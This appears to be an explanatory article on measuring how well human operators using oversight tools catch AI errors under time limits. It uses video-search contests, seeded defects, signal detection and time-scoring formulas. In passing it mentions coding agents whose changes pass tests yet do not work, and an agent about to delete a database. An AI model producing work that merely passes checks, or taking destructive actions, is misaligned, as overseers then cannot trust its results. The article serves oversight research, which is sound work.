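# Evaluating human oversight tools with human operators under time limits

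## What is being measured when a person works with a tool against the clock

Tests of human oversight tools measure how well a person using a particular interface can find an error, or the right item in a large body of records, within a time limit. These tests matter because many organisations deploy AI systems on the understanding that somebody will oversee them, which means watching the system, checking its work or searching its logs to catch and correct errors. The European Union's AI Act requires this oversight for high-risk systems, but only an experiment can show whether a person can do it in the time available. Some of the most developed experiments of this kind come from video search contests.

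### Two trials

A searcher has five minutes to find a short scene in an archive of about 3,800 hours of video. The scene, which plays repeatedly on a large screen, shows hands on a piano, then hands on a tablet displaying sheet music. Watching the whole archive would take more than five months, so she depends on a search program. She types a description, scans the thumbnails, changes the wording, opens a promising video and submits a passage. A server compares it with the right answer, and if it is wrong she can keep looking until the time runs out. The scene itself is from a real 2019 contest, where searchers received it as a written description (Rossetto, Gasser and colleagues, 2020, *Interactive Video Retrieval in the Age of Deep Learning*).

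The other trial is a code review. A coding agent, an AI program that plans software work, edits the files and runs commands by itself, has added a date filter to a company's billing report. The automatic tests pass. A reviewer has fifteen minutes to accept the work or send it back, using a display of the changed lines, the agent's summary and perhaps an AI assistant that comments on the changes. The experimenter knows that the total now omits invoices dated on the last day of a month, and that no test covers that day. This example is invented, but the type of fault is familiar. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) cites research on agent-written changes that pass their tests and still do not work.

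The operators are the people who monitor, check or search in a test, such as the searcher and the reviewer. The tool is the interface the operator works through, including any AI assistance inside it. In the code review, the tool includes the display of changes and the commenting assistant, but not the coding agent, whose work is under review. The operator and tool together form the joint system, which experimenters score on what the two achieve together. A trial is one operator doing one task once with one tool. The ground truth is the correct answer, such as the position of the piano scene or the missing invoices, which the experimenter knows and hides from the operator.

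*Performance Evaluation in Multimedia Retrieval* (Sauter, Gasser and colleagues, 2024) models this arrangement formally. A task consists of two functions. One determines what the operator sees at each moment, and the other gives every possible answer a value between 0 (irrelevant) and 1 (fully relevant), or marks it as undecidable. A submission consists of the answer, the participant who sent it, and the time since the task began. The participant is typically a human operator working with a retrieval system, and the submission does not separate the person's contribution from the system's.

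The searcher knows that the piano scene is in the archive, but the code reviewer doesn't know whether there is a fault to find. The base rate, which is the share of cases that contain something to catch, is 100 percent in the video search but might be 20 percent or 1 percent in a code review. When a reviewer finds nothing, an evaluator needs the ground truth to tell whether the reviewer missed a fault or the code was sound.

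### Why the parts do not predict the pair

A coding agent's benchmark score, the share of standard tasks it solves alone, cannot by itself show how safe its code is after human review, because that also depends on how many faulty jobs the reviewer catches. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a company's agent does sound work on 80 jobs out of 100. If the reviewer catches 15 of the 20 faulty jobs, 5 get through. If he catches only 5, 15 get through, although the agent's benchmark score is the same. Now suppose the company switches to a better agent, which fails on only 10 jobs, but in ways that are harder to see, so the reviewer catches only 2. Eight faulty jobs get through, more than the 5 that got through when the reviewer caught 15 of the weaker agent's faulty jobs. Even so, a better agent will often mean a better result.

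Measurements of search programs run into the same difficulty. Researchers commonly test such a program without an operator, by giving it a query and checking how high it ranks the right item. In *Can Agents Win the Video Browser Showdown?* (Jäckl, Vopálková and colleagues, 2026), AI agents operated a contest-winning search program on past contest tasks. In 46 percent of the successful searches for scenes described in text, the first query left the target outside the top 100 results. Many of those searches still ended quickly, because the agent reworded its query or switched to another search method. In four of 16 question-answering tasks, the system found the right video and inspected the right scene but still failed to extract the answer. People also reword queries and overlook things, so a ranking test is probably an incomplete guide to their results as well.

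Usability ratings record how easy or pleasant people find an interface, but a review can be easy because the reviewer is checking very little. Several developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. An interface that lays out the plan clearly would make this kind of review comfortable and might well earn a high rating, but the reviewer would still overlook the missing invoices if the plan looked sensible.

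*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar, proposes separate measures for the overseer, the AI system and the support tool. Those for the overseer include knowledge, motivation and mental load. Those for the AI system are its performance with and without oversight, and those for the tool are its interpretability and its effectiveness in detection. These measures can help explain a result, but somebody choosing between two tools needs to know the tool effect, which is the change in performance caused by swapping the tool while operators and tasks stay comparable.

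### Which kinds of oversight fit a timed test

Reviewing finished work is only part of what people do to keep an agent in check. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 and found four forms of oversight work:

- *A priori control* means setting limits before the agent starts, for example by listing files that it may never delete.
- *Co-planning* means working out the approach with the agent, often by splitting a large job into small pieces that are easy to test.
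- *Real-time monitoring* means following the agent's actions as it works and stopping it when it goes wrong.
- *Post hoc review* means checking and correcting the result afterwards.

The developers talked most about post hoc review and rarely monitored their agents in real time. The researchers suspect this was because the developers gave their agents small, quick jobs, so the habit may not carry over to agents that work for hours. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers acknowledge that their four-part division partly reflects the interview questions, which covered what people did before, during and after an agent's run.

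Post hoc review fits a timed test best. The work is complete, so every reviewer can receive the same material, the experimenter can know what is wrong with it, and the timing has an obvious start and end. But a single trial leaves out repeated review. Developers told the interviewers that each time an agent fixed something, they had to go over the code again because the agent might have changed other parts of it.

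A timed test can also measure real-time monitoring, but this takes more effort because an agent may act differently on each run and an operator who steps in changes what happens next. The experimenter therefore has to replay a recorded run or stage one, and score whether and how soon the operator notices the problem.

Co-planning is harder to score because there is seldom one correct plan. Evaluators can plant a flaw in a proposed plan and check whether the operator objects, but this turns planning into another kind of review. A priori control is even harder to score because its benefit is the errors it prevents across many later jobs. The limits that developers set also depend on the failures they have met or can imagine. A short trial could test whether an operator blocks a known hazard, but not how well the limits work over months of use.

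Some researchers would not count all of this as oversight. Langer and colleagues define oversight as monitoring and intervening to reduce risk, typically while the system is running, and treat training, design and organisational conditions as things that make it possible. This distinction matters because a team that prevents most errors by careful preparation may look no better on a timed review than a team that prepares nothing, since both receive the same faulty work to check.

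### The Video Browser Showdown

The video search trial above follows the format of the Video Browser Showdown, an annual contest first held in 2012 at a conference on multimedia research. The contest does not test oversight of AI, but it has had operators use tools under time limits in public for more than a decade. *Results of the 2025 Video Browser Showdown* (Rossetto, Schoeffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an edition with 17 teams and 37 participants. Each team used its own program to search the same archive of nearly 4,000 hours of video, most of it varied web video, with smaller collections of underwater footage and recordings of surgery.

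During the live contest, a central server shows each task to everybody at once, starts the clock, receives the answers and keeps the score. In 2025 the searchers had five minutes to find a scene shown as a clip, and novices had seven minutes to find one from a written description, which grew more detailed after 60 and 120 seconds. Finding one particular item is called known-item search, and the server can check the answers automatically. Other tasks asked for as many scenes as possible on a theme, or for the answer to a question about a video. Nobody can label an archive of that size in advance for every theme, so human judges assessed these answers during the contest.

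Teams may use any automatic search, but the rules forbid using the clip or its frames as a query. The operator has to notice what is distinctive about the scene and turn it into words or some other search, so the result depends partly on the operator.

The 2025 Video Browser Showdown had an expert session, in which developers operated their own systems, and a novice session, in which people who had not seen the systems before operated them. In the call for the 2027 contest on its website, the organisers say that there will be no novice session and that only developers will take part. This limits what the ranking can show about how well a tool works for other people. According to the call for a 2026 session on video retrieval for beginners, in *Special Session Papers* from CBMI, a conference on multimedia indexing, developers usually operate these systems in contests, so usability for other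 people is not properly measured.

The format comes from experiments in text search. In the 1960s Cyril Cleverdon, at Cranfield in England, introduced the test collection, a fixed set of documents with known relevant answers for comparing search methods. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built on it in the 1990s with its Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which added an interactive track with human searchers at the third conference. NIST's *Overview* of the 2000 edition gives the track's goal as examining the process of searching as well as its results. Six research groups tested 12 system variants that year, and the design supported comparisons only between variants tested at the same site. TRECVID, which split off from TREC in 2003, extended interactive search to video. According to Sauter and colleagues, VideOlympics, a live event, then added an audience and a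 running scoreboard, and the Showdown adopted that format.

### Where the differences between scores come from

When one joint system scores higher than another, the tool is only one possible reason. A simple way to write down the others is

score = average + tool + operator + task + combinations of these + chance,

where each term stands for the amount by which that factor raises or lowers the result. The clock affects all of them, since it decides when the trial stops.

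In the expert session of the Video Browser Showdown, the tool and the operator change together because each developer uses the program that he or she helped to build. A win may therefore reflect a good program, a skilled searcher or long practice. The pairing of tool and operator also matters, since the Showdown's *Hall of Fame* names different tools as the best expert system and the best novice system of 2025. Sauter and colleagues recommend logging what operators do inside the program to help separate the system's performance from the person's. Such logs can show that a searcher never opened a useful filter, but not how she would have done with a rival tool.

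Tasks that look alike can differ greatly in difficulty. Jäckl and colleagues compared AI agents with human experts at finding a scene from a clip, although the agents had to work from a written description of the clip. The agents came close to the experts on varied web video, but they fell far behind on underwater footage, where one dive looks much like another, and found none of the surgical scenes. The researchers call the comparison with people only indicative, but the choice of archive clearly made a large difference to the agents' measured performance.

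The same search can count as a success or a failure depending on the time limit. An operator who needs five minutes and ten seconds fails under a five-minute limit but succeeds under a seven-minute one. When hints arrive during the task, a limit of 100 seconds would end the trial before the last hint appeared.

Results vary by chance even when everything else is equal. Three runs of the same AI agents, with the same tool and the same machine-written task descriptions, each solved 11 or 12 of 16 question-answering tasks. A human searcher may also happen on the right word in her first query. The Showdown's rules can magnify such luck. Its overall result for 2025 used each team's best expert score and best novice score, so a team with more operators had more chances at a good one. Researchers can estimate the role of chance for a program by rerunning it on the same task, but they cannot do so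 directly with a person, because a searcher who has found a scene once knows where it is.

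## Tasks with known answers and the scoring of detection

Video search contests establish the ground truth for their tasks in several ways, which differ in how much effort they take and how easily they go wrong. Designers of oversight tests have much the same choices, with the added difficulty that some cases should contain nothing to find.

### Answers to search tasks

Known-item search takes the least work to score. According to *Searching Personal Collections* (2024), Swanson in 1972 distinguished it from subject search, which aims to find everything on a topic, and reference search, which aims to answer a specific question. The Video Browser Showdown has a task type similar to each of the three.

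For a known-item task, the organisers choose a segment of video and record its position before the contest, so nobody has to judge the answers. The weak point is the description, which must fit only that segment in an archive of thousands of hours. If the description is revealed in stages, an answer can fit everything shown so far and still count as an error. One component of the AI agents that Jäckl and colleagues tested made 28 wrong submissions before the last sentence of the description appeared. When the researchers later gave it the full description, it rejected 26 of them. Many of these answers may have fitted everything the agents had read at the time.

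In ad hoc search, the searcher collects scenes on a theme, such as people playing a musical instrument alone. Awad's *TREC 2025 Ad-hoc Video Search (AVS) Track Overview* describes how NIST still uses this task to measure progress in video search. Eight researchers did the live judging at the Showdown in 2025. In 2019, some themes produced so many correct scenes in the expert session that the organisers narrowed them for the novices, changing "inside a moving car", for example, to two people talking to each other inside a moving car. The experts' and novices' results on these tasks are therefore not directly comparable, as Rossetto and colleagues point out in their analysis of that contest.

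These judgments are also hard to reuse, because they cover only what somebody submitted on the day. When Jäckl and colleagues ran their agents on old tasks, they gave each new answer the verdict of the nearest archived submission from the same video, if the two were no more than one second apart. They left all other answers unjudged, although some may have been right. A new tool therefore gets no credit for correct scenes that no earlier team submitted.

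Judges also disagree with one another. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) tests how much this matters on a text search collection from TREC. Two new annotators rejudged the results for every topic. Their agreement was low, but the ranking of the search systems hardly changed. The researchers also scored the new annotators as if they were search systems. Because the topics were ambiguous, they put the realistic ceiling at about 0.81 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering of the first ten results. Such disagreement has little effect on a comparison of two tools, but it makes an absolute score hard to interpret.

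In question answering, which the Showdown introduced in 2024, the searcher finds a video and extracts a fact from it. According to *Results of the 2024 Video Browser Showdown* (Rossetto, Schoeffmann and colleagues, 2025), each question comes with a clip because the organisers could not guarantee a single answer to a question about the whole archive. "How many nights are shown in this video?", for example, has one answer for a given video. Judges assess the answers because teams may reply in different languages or word a correct answer differently.

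Sauter and colleagues note that the solution to such a task may not be an item in the collection, since the searcher has to derive it from several items. Many questions in an audit of AI logs have this form. To write the answer key for "How often did the agent open customer records without permission?", somebody has to decide what counts as permission and go through all the relevant logs.

All these tasks depend on operators understanding the question as its author meant it. *Improving Query and Assessment Quality in Text-Based Video Retrieval Evaluation* (2023) warns that results can mislead when a team pursues a partly wrong goal. It proposes a process for refining task wording and preparing judges beforehand, and reports that participants found the resulting tasks clearer.

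### How the searcher learns what to look for

In the contest, a searcher can look at the target clip at any time. Somebody investigating an incident with an AI system is more likely to start from a complaint or a half-remembered conversation. *Searching Personal Collections* describes a 1989 experiment by Allen in which 44 people tried to recall a short research paper they had read three weeks earlier. Such research suggests that people remember what an item was about much better than its name or where they filed it. A search test that gives operators exact names and dates is therefore often easier than a real investigation.

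Willis, Bernstein and Rossetto (2024), in *Task Presentation and Human Perception in Interactive Video Retrieval*, measured how much the form of the target affects search. They gave 200 people recruited online three minutes per task to find a scene among about 500 other videos. Everybody used the same simple text search. Each person did five tasks with a different form of target in each, and the researchers rotated the forms so that every scene appeared in all five. Two of the forms imitated fading memory by blurring and fading the parts of the clip that software rated as least memorable. Another was a clip that an AI model generated from a description of the scene or from one of its frames.

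| What the participant saw | Tasks solved | Average time when solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original clip | 117 of 197 (59%) | 98 seconds |
| Clip with forgettable regions blurred | 104 of 199 (52%) | 96 seconds |
| Clip with forgettable frames blurred | 91 of 198 (46%) | 105 seconds |
| Short written description | 33 of 196 (17%) | 118 seconds |
| AI-generated clip | 6 of 198 (3%) | 131 seconds |

With the same tool and the same scenes, the success rate ranged from 3 to 59 percent depending on how the target was presented. The written description was at a particular disadvantage because it gave only the first of the three hints that searchers receive in the original contest task. The experiment also used only five scenes, and nobody solved the task in which another video in the collection looked more like the AI-generated clip than the real target did. Some participants searched for features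 of the presentation, with queries such as "kayak blurry" and "AI generated climber".

The results also depended on what counted as a correct answer. Of the 472 submissions for written descriptions, 240 came from the right video but missed the target segment. Accepting any point in the right video would have made the participants look far more successful. An evaluator has to choose a rule that fits the job. Finding the right log file may be enough for an investigator who will read it anyway, but not for an automatic system that acts on a single entry.

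Willis and colleagues criticise the contest for playing the clip in a loop, because repeated viewing under time pressure encourages searchers to notice a watermark or a small detail of the landscape that someone who saw the video once would probably have missed or forgotten. They did not compare single and repeated viewing. They suggest showing people a scene and asking them to find it later, which would test memory itself instead of imitating it with blur.

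Contest organisers have tried other ways to simulate memory. In 2019 they showed the clip clearly at first, then gradually blurred it until only the main objects were recognisable. They also switched to a new video archive that year, so the effect of the blurring cannot be isolated. *Evaluating Keyframe Layouts for Visual Known-Item Search in Homogeneous Collections* (2025) used a single still image as the target, on the grounds that people rarely hold a whole video in mind.

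The 2025 Showdown added a task in which searchers could ask questions. Three senior judges watched the clip in a loop for 100 seconds, gave a summary of 13 to 36 words, and then answered the searchers' questions. This is closer to an investigator interviewing a witness, but Rossetto and colleagues caution that the task is harder to compare between sessions because different people ask different questions and so receive different hints.

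People also leave out details when they describe a scene for somebody else. Jäckl and colleagues had six computer science graduates watch clips for three minutes each and write descriptions for the agents to search with. On the question-answering tasks, the agents solved between 7 and 12 of 16 with these descriptions and 11 or 12 with machine-written ones. Missing details had prevented the agents from finding the right video. An operator can therefore do poorly because the person who briefed them left out details.

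### Natural errors and seeded defects

For a test of oversight, an evaluator can collect errors that AI systems have really made or plant errors on purpose.

Natural errors are more realistic test material, but experts have to find them first. If one job in a hundred is faulty, they have to examine about 5,000 jobs to collect 50 faulty ones, and a second expert has to check at least some of the labels. Starting from jobs that later led to a bug report saves much of this work, but it leaves out the faults nobody has noticed, which are the ones oversight most needs to catch.

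Expert labels are also incomplete. When an operator flags a real fault that the experts overlooked, the flag counts as a false alarm. Evaluators can correct some of these mistakes by asking experts to recheck every flagged case after the test, without telling them which tool the operator used. This review does not find faults that both the experts and the operators missed.

A seeded defect is an error the experimenter deliberately places in the material. In the billing example from the previous section, she could start with a correct date filter and change "up to and including" the last day of the month to "before" it. She then knows what is wrong and where. She can also keep the correct version as a matching sound case and give each reviewer only one of the two. If reviewers reject the faulty version more often than the sound one, the defect is the likely reason, because the two versions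 are otherwise identical.

Detection depends heavily on whether the operator receives a warning. A visible defect fails at least one check that the operator can see, such as an automatic test for the last day of the month that shows up in red. A silent defect passes every such check. Visible defects mainly test whether the operator notices and acts on a warning, while silent ones test whether the operator can find a fault without one. If reviewers catch all of 10 visible defects but only 2 of 10 silent ones, the combined hit rate of 60 percent hides that they missed 8 of the 10 silent ones.

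Seeding defects takes less work than searching for rare natural errors, but each defect still requires skill to create. For a silent defect, the experimenter needs a hidden test that fails on the faulty version and passes on the sound one, to prove that the fault is real. She also has to check the original for natural errors, because a reviewer who sends the work back may have found one of them. Reviewers should say what is wrong and where, because otherwise someone who rejects a code change over its variable names would be credited with detecting the seeded defect.

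Seeded defects can help estimate how many natural errors are left. Suppose reviewers catch 15 of 20 seeded defects and also find 9 natural errors. If both kinds are equally easy to find, reviewers caught about three quarters of the natural errors too, so there were about 12 and about 3 remain. That assumption is weak because people tend to plant errors that they can think of and describe in a line, while an AI system may get a requirement wrong in a way that affects the whole design. Difficulty also varies widely even among seeded coding defects.

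Some problems affect natural and seeded errors alike:

- *Several defensible answers.* Two competent reviewers may disagree about whether slow but correct code should go back.
- *Ambiguous requirements.* If the request asks for invoices "between 1 and 31 March", a reviewer might accept a filter that stops at the end of 30 March, and his own standard of correctness may shift as he works through the cases.
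- *Operators who expect a trap.* People who know that they are in an experiment on catching errors will look harder for one and may flag more cases than they would at work.
- *Leaked tasks.* Participants talk to each other, and AI assistants may have met published tasks and answers during training.

Experimenters can find ambiguous tasks by giving them to a few experts who have not seen the answer key. If the experts disagree, the experimenters can rewrite the requirement or drop the task. But dropping every disputed task leaves only clear ones, so operators will look better than they would in ordinary work, which includes both.

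To keep reviewers from expecting a trap, evaluators can include many sound cases and not say how many are faulty. An organisation can go further and plant defects in real work, but it then needs the reviewers' general consent in advance and a reliable way to remove every defect before the work goes live.

Leaks are harder to fix. The Showdown publishes its past tasks and results, which allowed Jäckl and colleagues to run their experiment. They state that the AI models must not have prior knowledge of the whole video collection. A similar condition applies to an AI assistant inside an oversight tool, and evaluators usually have to write new tasks to be sure they meet it.

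### Separating skill from readiness to flag

When each case has a known answer, the evaluator can score an operator's decisions with two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty cases that the operator flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound cases that the operator flags. An operator who flags every case has a perfect hit rate, and one who flags nothing has no false alarms, so neither rate is informative alone.

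An ordinary known-item search gives no false-alarm rate in this sense, because the target is always present. *Evaluating Keyframe Layouts for Visual Known-Item Search in Homogeneous Collections* describes an experiment that also included searches where the target was missing from the candidates. Such trials show how often operators choose something that only resembles the target.

Signal detection theory combines the two rates. It assumes that each case gives the operator some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Faulty cases give more evidence on average, but the amounts overlap, and the operator flags every case above some cut-off. If the evidence from sound cases and from faulty cases follows two bell curves of equal width, two numbers describe the operator's performance:

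d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a standard bell curve. A proportion of 0.50 gives 0, 0.80 gives about 0.84 and 0.20 gives about −0.84. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves and shows how well the operator can tell faulty cases from sound ones. The response criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive value means the operator needs a lot of evidence to flag a case, and a negative value means the operator flags cases readily.

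Take two invented tools for reviewing an agent's code. With tool A, reviewers flag 80 percent of faulty jobs and 20 percent of sound ones:

d′ = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 and c = 0

With tool B, they flag 60 percent of faulty jobs and 7 percent of sound ones:

d′ = 0.25 − (−1.48) = 1.73 and c = 0.61

Reviewers tell good work from bad about equally well with either tool, but with B they need more evidence before they flag a job, perhaps because its display looks reassuring or because sending work back takes more clicks. B therefore has a lower hit rate and a lower false alarm rate than A, so comparing the tools on only one of these rates would make one of them seem better.

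The same calculation can be applied to real data from Jäckl and colleagues, who added an automatic checker that looked for evidence against each scene the agents had submitted for ad hoc tasks. It rejected 56 of the 169 submissions that judges had marked wrong (H = 0.33) and 27 of the 552 marked right (F = 0.05), which gives a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about 1.0. The checker separated right from wrong less well than the reviewers in the invented example, and its cut-off for rejection was high. A lower cut-off would have caught more of the wrong submissions but also rejected more of the right ones.

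If the two curves differ in width, d′ changes with the criterion, and a difference in readiness can look like a difference in skill. To check this, evaluators can ask operators how confident they are in each decision and calculate H and F at several confidence cut-offs. The formulas also give no usable value when an operator catches every fault or raises no false alarms, because z is then infinite. Evaluators often correct for this by adding half a case to the number flagged and one case to the total before calculating each rate.

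### When faults are rare

An operator's hit rate does not tell a manager how many of the operator's flags are right, because this also depends on the base rate. When half of all jobs are faulty, 80 percent of the flags raised with tool A are right and about 90 percent of those raised with tool B. When only 1 percent are faulty, the figures fall to about 4 and 8 percent. The reason is that sound jobs now greatly outnumber faulty ones, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces many more false flags than true ones. Here are the results for 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are faulty, with a reviewer who never flags anything for comparison:

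| | Tool A | Tool B | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty jobs caught | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| Faulty jobs missed | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Sound jobs flagged | 1,980 | 693 | 0 |
| Share of flags that are right | 4% | 8% | no flags |
| Accuracy (share of all decisions that are right) | 80% | 93% | 99% |

When 1 percent of the jobs are faulty, a reviewer who flags none of them has the highest accuracy, because he is right about the 99 percent that are sound. Accuracy also ranks the tools differently depending on how many jobs are faulty. Tool A scores 80 percent and tool B 76.5 percent when half of the jobs are faulty, but B is well ahead when 1 percent are, even though the reviewers' hit and false-alarm rates with each tool are the same in both calculations. In practice these rates may also change, since operators can behave differently when faults are rare.

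Many experiments use a high base rate because they would otherwise need thousands of sound cases. Their estimates of H and F can still be useful, but evaluators have to recalculate the share of correct flags for the base rate expected in actual use.

### The cost of a miss and of a false alarm

The choice between the two tools depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If p is the base rate, the average cost of mistakes per job is

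p × (1 − H) × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × F × cost of a false alarm.

In the 10,000 jobs above, tool A prevents 20 more misses than tool B but causes 1,287 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a miss does more than about 64 times as much harm as a false alarm. When half of the jobs are faulty, tool A is better if a miss does more than 0.65 times as much harm.

Suppose a false alarm costs €10 of a developer's time. If a missed fault costs €500 to fix, mistakes cost €29,800 with tool A and €26,930 with tool B, so B is cheaper. If a missed fault costs €1,000, the totals are €39,800 and €46,930, so A is cheaper. Missing a fault that could expose medical records could cost much more still, but the amount is difficult to estimate.

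Because the tools discriminate about equally, the company could also keep tool B and ask its reviewers to flag more readily. Under the bell-curve model, the cheapest criterion is

c = ln[((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ d′,

where ln is the natural logarithm. At a base rate of 1 percent and a cost of €1,000 per miss, this comes to almost exactly 0. Reviewers who used tool B with that criterion would catch about 81 percent of faulty jobs and flag about 19 percent of sound ones, nearly the same as with tool A. The company would need another trial to find out whether a new instruction can move its reviewers that far.

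## What a time limit does and how time enters the score

A hit rate means little unless the reader knows how long the operators had. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of faulty jobs in fifteen minutes each might catch only half of them in five. The previous section's cost comparison of the two review tools also left out the reviewers' time, which an organisation has to pay for. An evaluator therefore has to choose a time limit and decide how many seconds of reviewer time should count as much as one mistake.

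### The trade-off between speed and accuracy

People usually make more mistakes when they hurry. Plotted against time, the share of correct answers tends to rise steeply at first and then flatten. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, cite an earlier experiment in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same stranger. Participants were right about 60 percent of the time when they saw the photographs for 0.2 seconds, and nearly 90 percent of the time when they had two seconds or no limit. In other experiments people still did worse with two seconds than with ten or thirty, so the point where the curve flattens varies.

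Each combination of operator and tool has its own curve of accuracy over time. A tool can raise the curve, so that operators get more right in the same time, or it can leave the curve unchanged and make them work longer. An extra confirmation screen might only make them work longer. An evaluator has to record time as well as accuracy to tell these effects apart.

A test with one time limit samples one point on each curve. Suppose operators try ten tasks with each of two invented search tools, also called A and B. With A they find the target after 90, 100, 120, 130, 150, 160, 180, 200 and 220 seconds, and fail once. With B they find it after 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120 seconds, and fail five times. If they would have searched in the same way under any limit, the results are:

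| Time limit | Solved with A | Solved with B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 120 seconds | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 150 seconds | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 300 seconds | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Somebody who ran only a two-minute test would choose B, and somebody who ran only a five-minute test would choose A.

### Limits, budgets and rewards for speed

The Video Browser Showdown sets a time limit for each task, so a hard task can't use up the time for the next one and every operator attempts every task. Sauter and colleagues note that the organisers can also end a task early, for example once every participant has solved it. But with a limit per task, operators don't have to decide how to divide their time between tasks, as many overseers do. A code reviewer, for example, may spend a minute on a corrected spelling mistake and half an hour on a change to the payment system.

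A time limit on the whole session lets the operator decide how long to spend on each item. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment on financial incentives, used this kind of limit. Participants saw a distorted image with an AI's suggested label, and either accepted the label or chose one of 16 labels themselves. The researchers measured how many images each person completed within the limit and how accurate the results were. Accepting a label leaves more time for the remaining images, so a session limit can itself encourage people to rely on the AI.

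Session budgets also make results harder to compare, because slow operators never reach the last tasks. The evaluator has to decide how to score those tasks. An unreached task counts as a delay if unreviewed code waits until the next day, but if the code goes live automatically, every fault in it counts as a miss.

The evaluator can instead let operators take as long as they like and reward them for speed. This shows how long people choose to spend on a case, but the result depends on whether they understand the reward and care about it. The Showdown combines a time limit with a reward for speed.

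### Trials that run out of time

A censored trial is one that the time limit stopped, so nobody knows how long the task would have taken. The 300-second limit censors one of the ten trials with search tool A and five of the ten with B.

The simplest average leaves these trials out. Solved tasks took 150 seconds on average with A and 80 seconds with B, so B looks almost twice as fast. But B's average covers only the five tasks that its operators managed to solve. Counting each unsolved task as 300 seconds reverses the order:

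A: (9 × 150 + 1 × 300) ÷ 10 = 165 seconds

B: (5 × 80 + 5 × 300) ÷ 10 = 190 seconds

Even this calculation favours B, because every unsolved task would have taken longer than 300 seconds and B has more of them.

A survival curve shows the whole course of the trials. The name comes from medicine, where the curve gives the share of patients still alive at each point after treatment. Here S(t) is the share of tasks still unsolved after t seconds. At 120 seconds it is 70 percent for A and 50 percent for B, and at 300 seconds it is 10 percent for A and still 50 percent for B. The restricted mean time is the area under this curve up to a chosen limit L:

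restricted mean time = ∫₀ᴸ S(t) dt

When only the time limit L stops trials, the restricted mean equals the average time with each unsolved task counted as L, so at 300 seconds it is again 165 seconds for A and 190 for B. With a limit of 200 seconds, it would be 153 for A and 140 for B, although operators would have solved eight tasks with A and only five with B. B would have the lower mean because its early successes would still offset its additional failures. Evaluators should therefore report the share of tasks solved along with the restricted mean.

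Sometimes a trial ends early for another reason, such as a computer crash. The Kaplan-Meier method counts such a trial as running until it stopped. Each time an operator solves a task, the method multiplies S by the share of running trials that remain unsolved. With tool B, S falls to 0.9 at 40 seconds and 0.8 at 60 seconds, when eight trials are still running. If a crash ends one of them at 70 seconds, seven remain, and the next solution at 80 seconds reduces S to 0.8 × 6/7, or about 0.69. The method is reasonable here only if the crash had nothing to do with how the search was going. An operator who gives up after 70 seconds was probably doing badly, so the evaluator should count that task as unsolved for the full 300 seconds.

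If the evaluator averages only the reviewing times, approving a faulty job after two minutes will look efficient. For faulty jobs, S(t) should therefore be the share of faults that reviewers have not caught by time t, and a wrongly approved job should count as uncaught until the limit.

Leaving out censored trials does little harm when there are very few of them. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation. The researchers excluded 68 of 60,320 rounds (about 0.1 percent) because the participant had reached a 60-second limit, and the share was similar in both groups. In contrast, leaving out B's censored trials would discard half of the data.

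### How the contest prices a mistake

After the 2022 Showdown, the three best teams took part in a longer evaluation with 57 tasks and four operators per tool. As Schall, Bailer and colleagues, in *Interactive Multimodal Video Search*, explain, the limit was 300 seconds and each solved task earned

50 + (300 − t) ÷ 6 − 10w

points, where t is the number of seconds until the correct submission and w is the number of wrong submissions. An unsolved task earned nothing. A searcher who found the scene after two minutes with one wrong submission received 50 + 30 − 10 = 70 points.

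When there are no wrong submissions, the formula is equivalent to counting an unsolved task as 600 seconds, twice the limit, and awarding one point for every six seconds below 600. It therefore penalizes failure more than the restricted mean does. Search tool A would average 67.5 points and B about 43. In the evaluation, operators solved 199 of 228 trials with one tool and 198 with each of the other two, so nearly all the difference between the tools' scores came from speed and wrong submissions.

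The formula also affects when guessing is better than checking. A searcher who has found a promising scene can submit it at once or spend 30 seconds checking it. The check takes 5 points off the score whether or not the scene is right, and a wrong guess takes off 10, so guessing gives a better average score when the chance of being wrong is below one half. More generally, if a check takes s seconds and would show whether the scene is right, guessing is better when the chance of being wrong is below s/60. A six-second check is worthwhile if that chance is above 10 percent, while a check of a minute or more is never worthwhile.

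Two other features of the contest encourage guessing. The server immediately reports whether an answer is right, so searchers can check an answer by submitting it. An unsolved task earns nothing, so a searcher who is about to run out of time loses nothing by submitting whatever is on the screen.

It is unclear whether later contests weigh delay against mistakes at the same rate. Sauter and colleagues describe the Showdown's scores as penalising both, and Rossetto and colleagues report the 2025 scores without the formula. The rate would also depend on the length of the task. If the organisers spread the 50 points for speed over the seven minutes now allowed for some tasks, a 30-second check would reduce the score by about 3.6 points, and guessing would score better on average than checking only when the chance of being wrong was below 36 percent.

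In 2022, a team's time was that of its fastest member, because the team, usually two operators, received its score as soon as one of them solved the task. In 2024 and 2025, the organisers scored team members individually. Individual scores are more useful if each investigator will work alone, while a team score suits an organisation that assigns two investigators to every incident and needs only one of them to succeed.

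The contest penalises a wrong submission as much as one minute of work, which is far too lenient towards mistakes for most oversight. Suppose a reviewer's time costs €60 an hour and a missed fault costs €500 to fix. A 30-second check then costs €0.50, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a miss by more than one in a thousand. A wrong approval also differs from a wrong submission because no server rejects it, so the reviewer doesn't know to keep looking. But seconds can be valuable when an operator is watching an agent that is about to delete a database.

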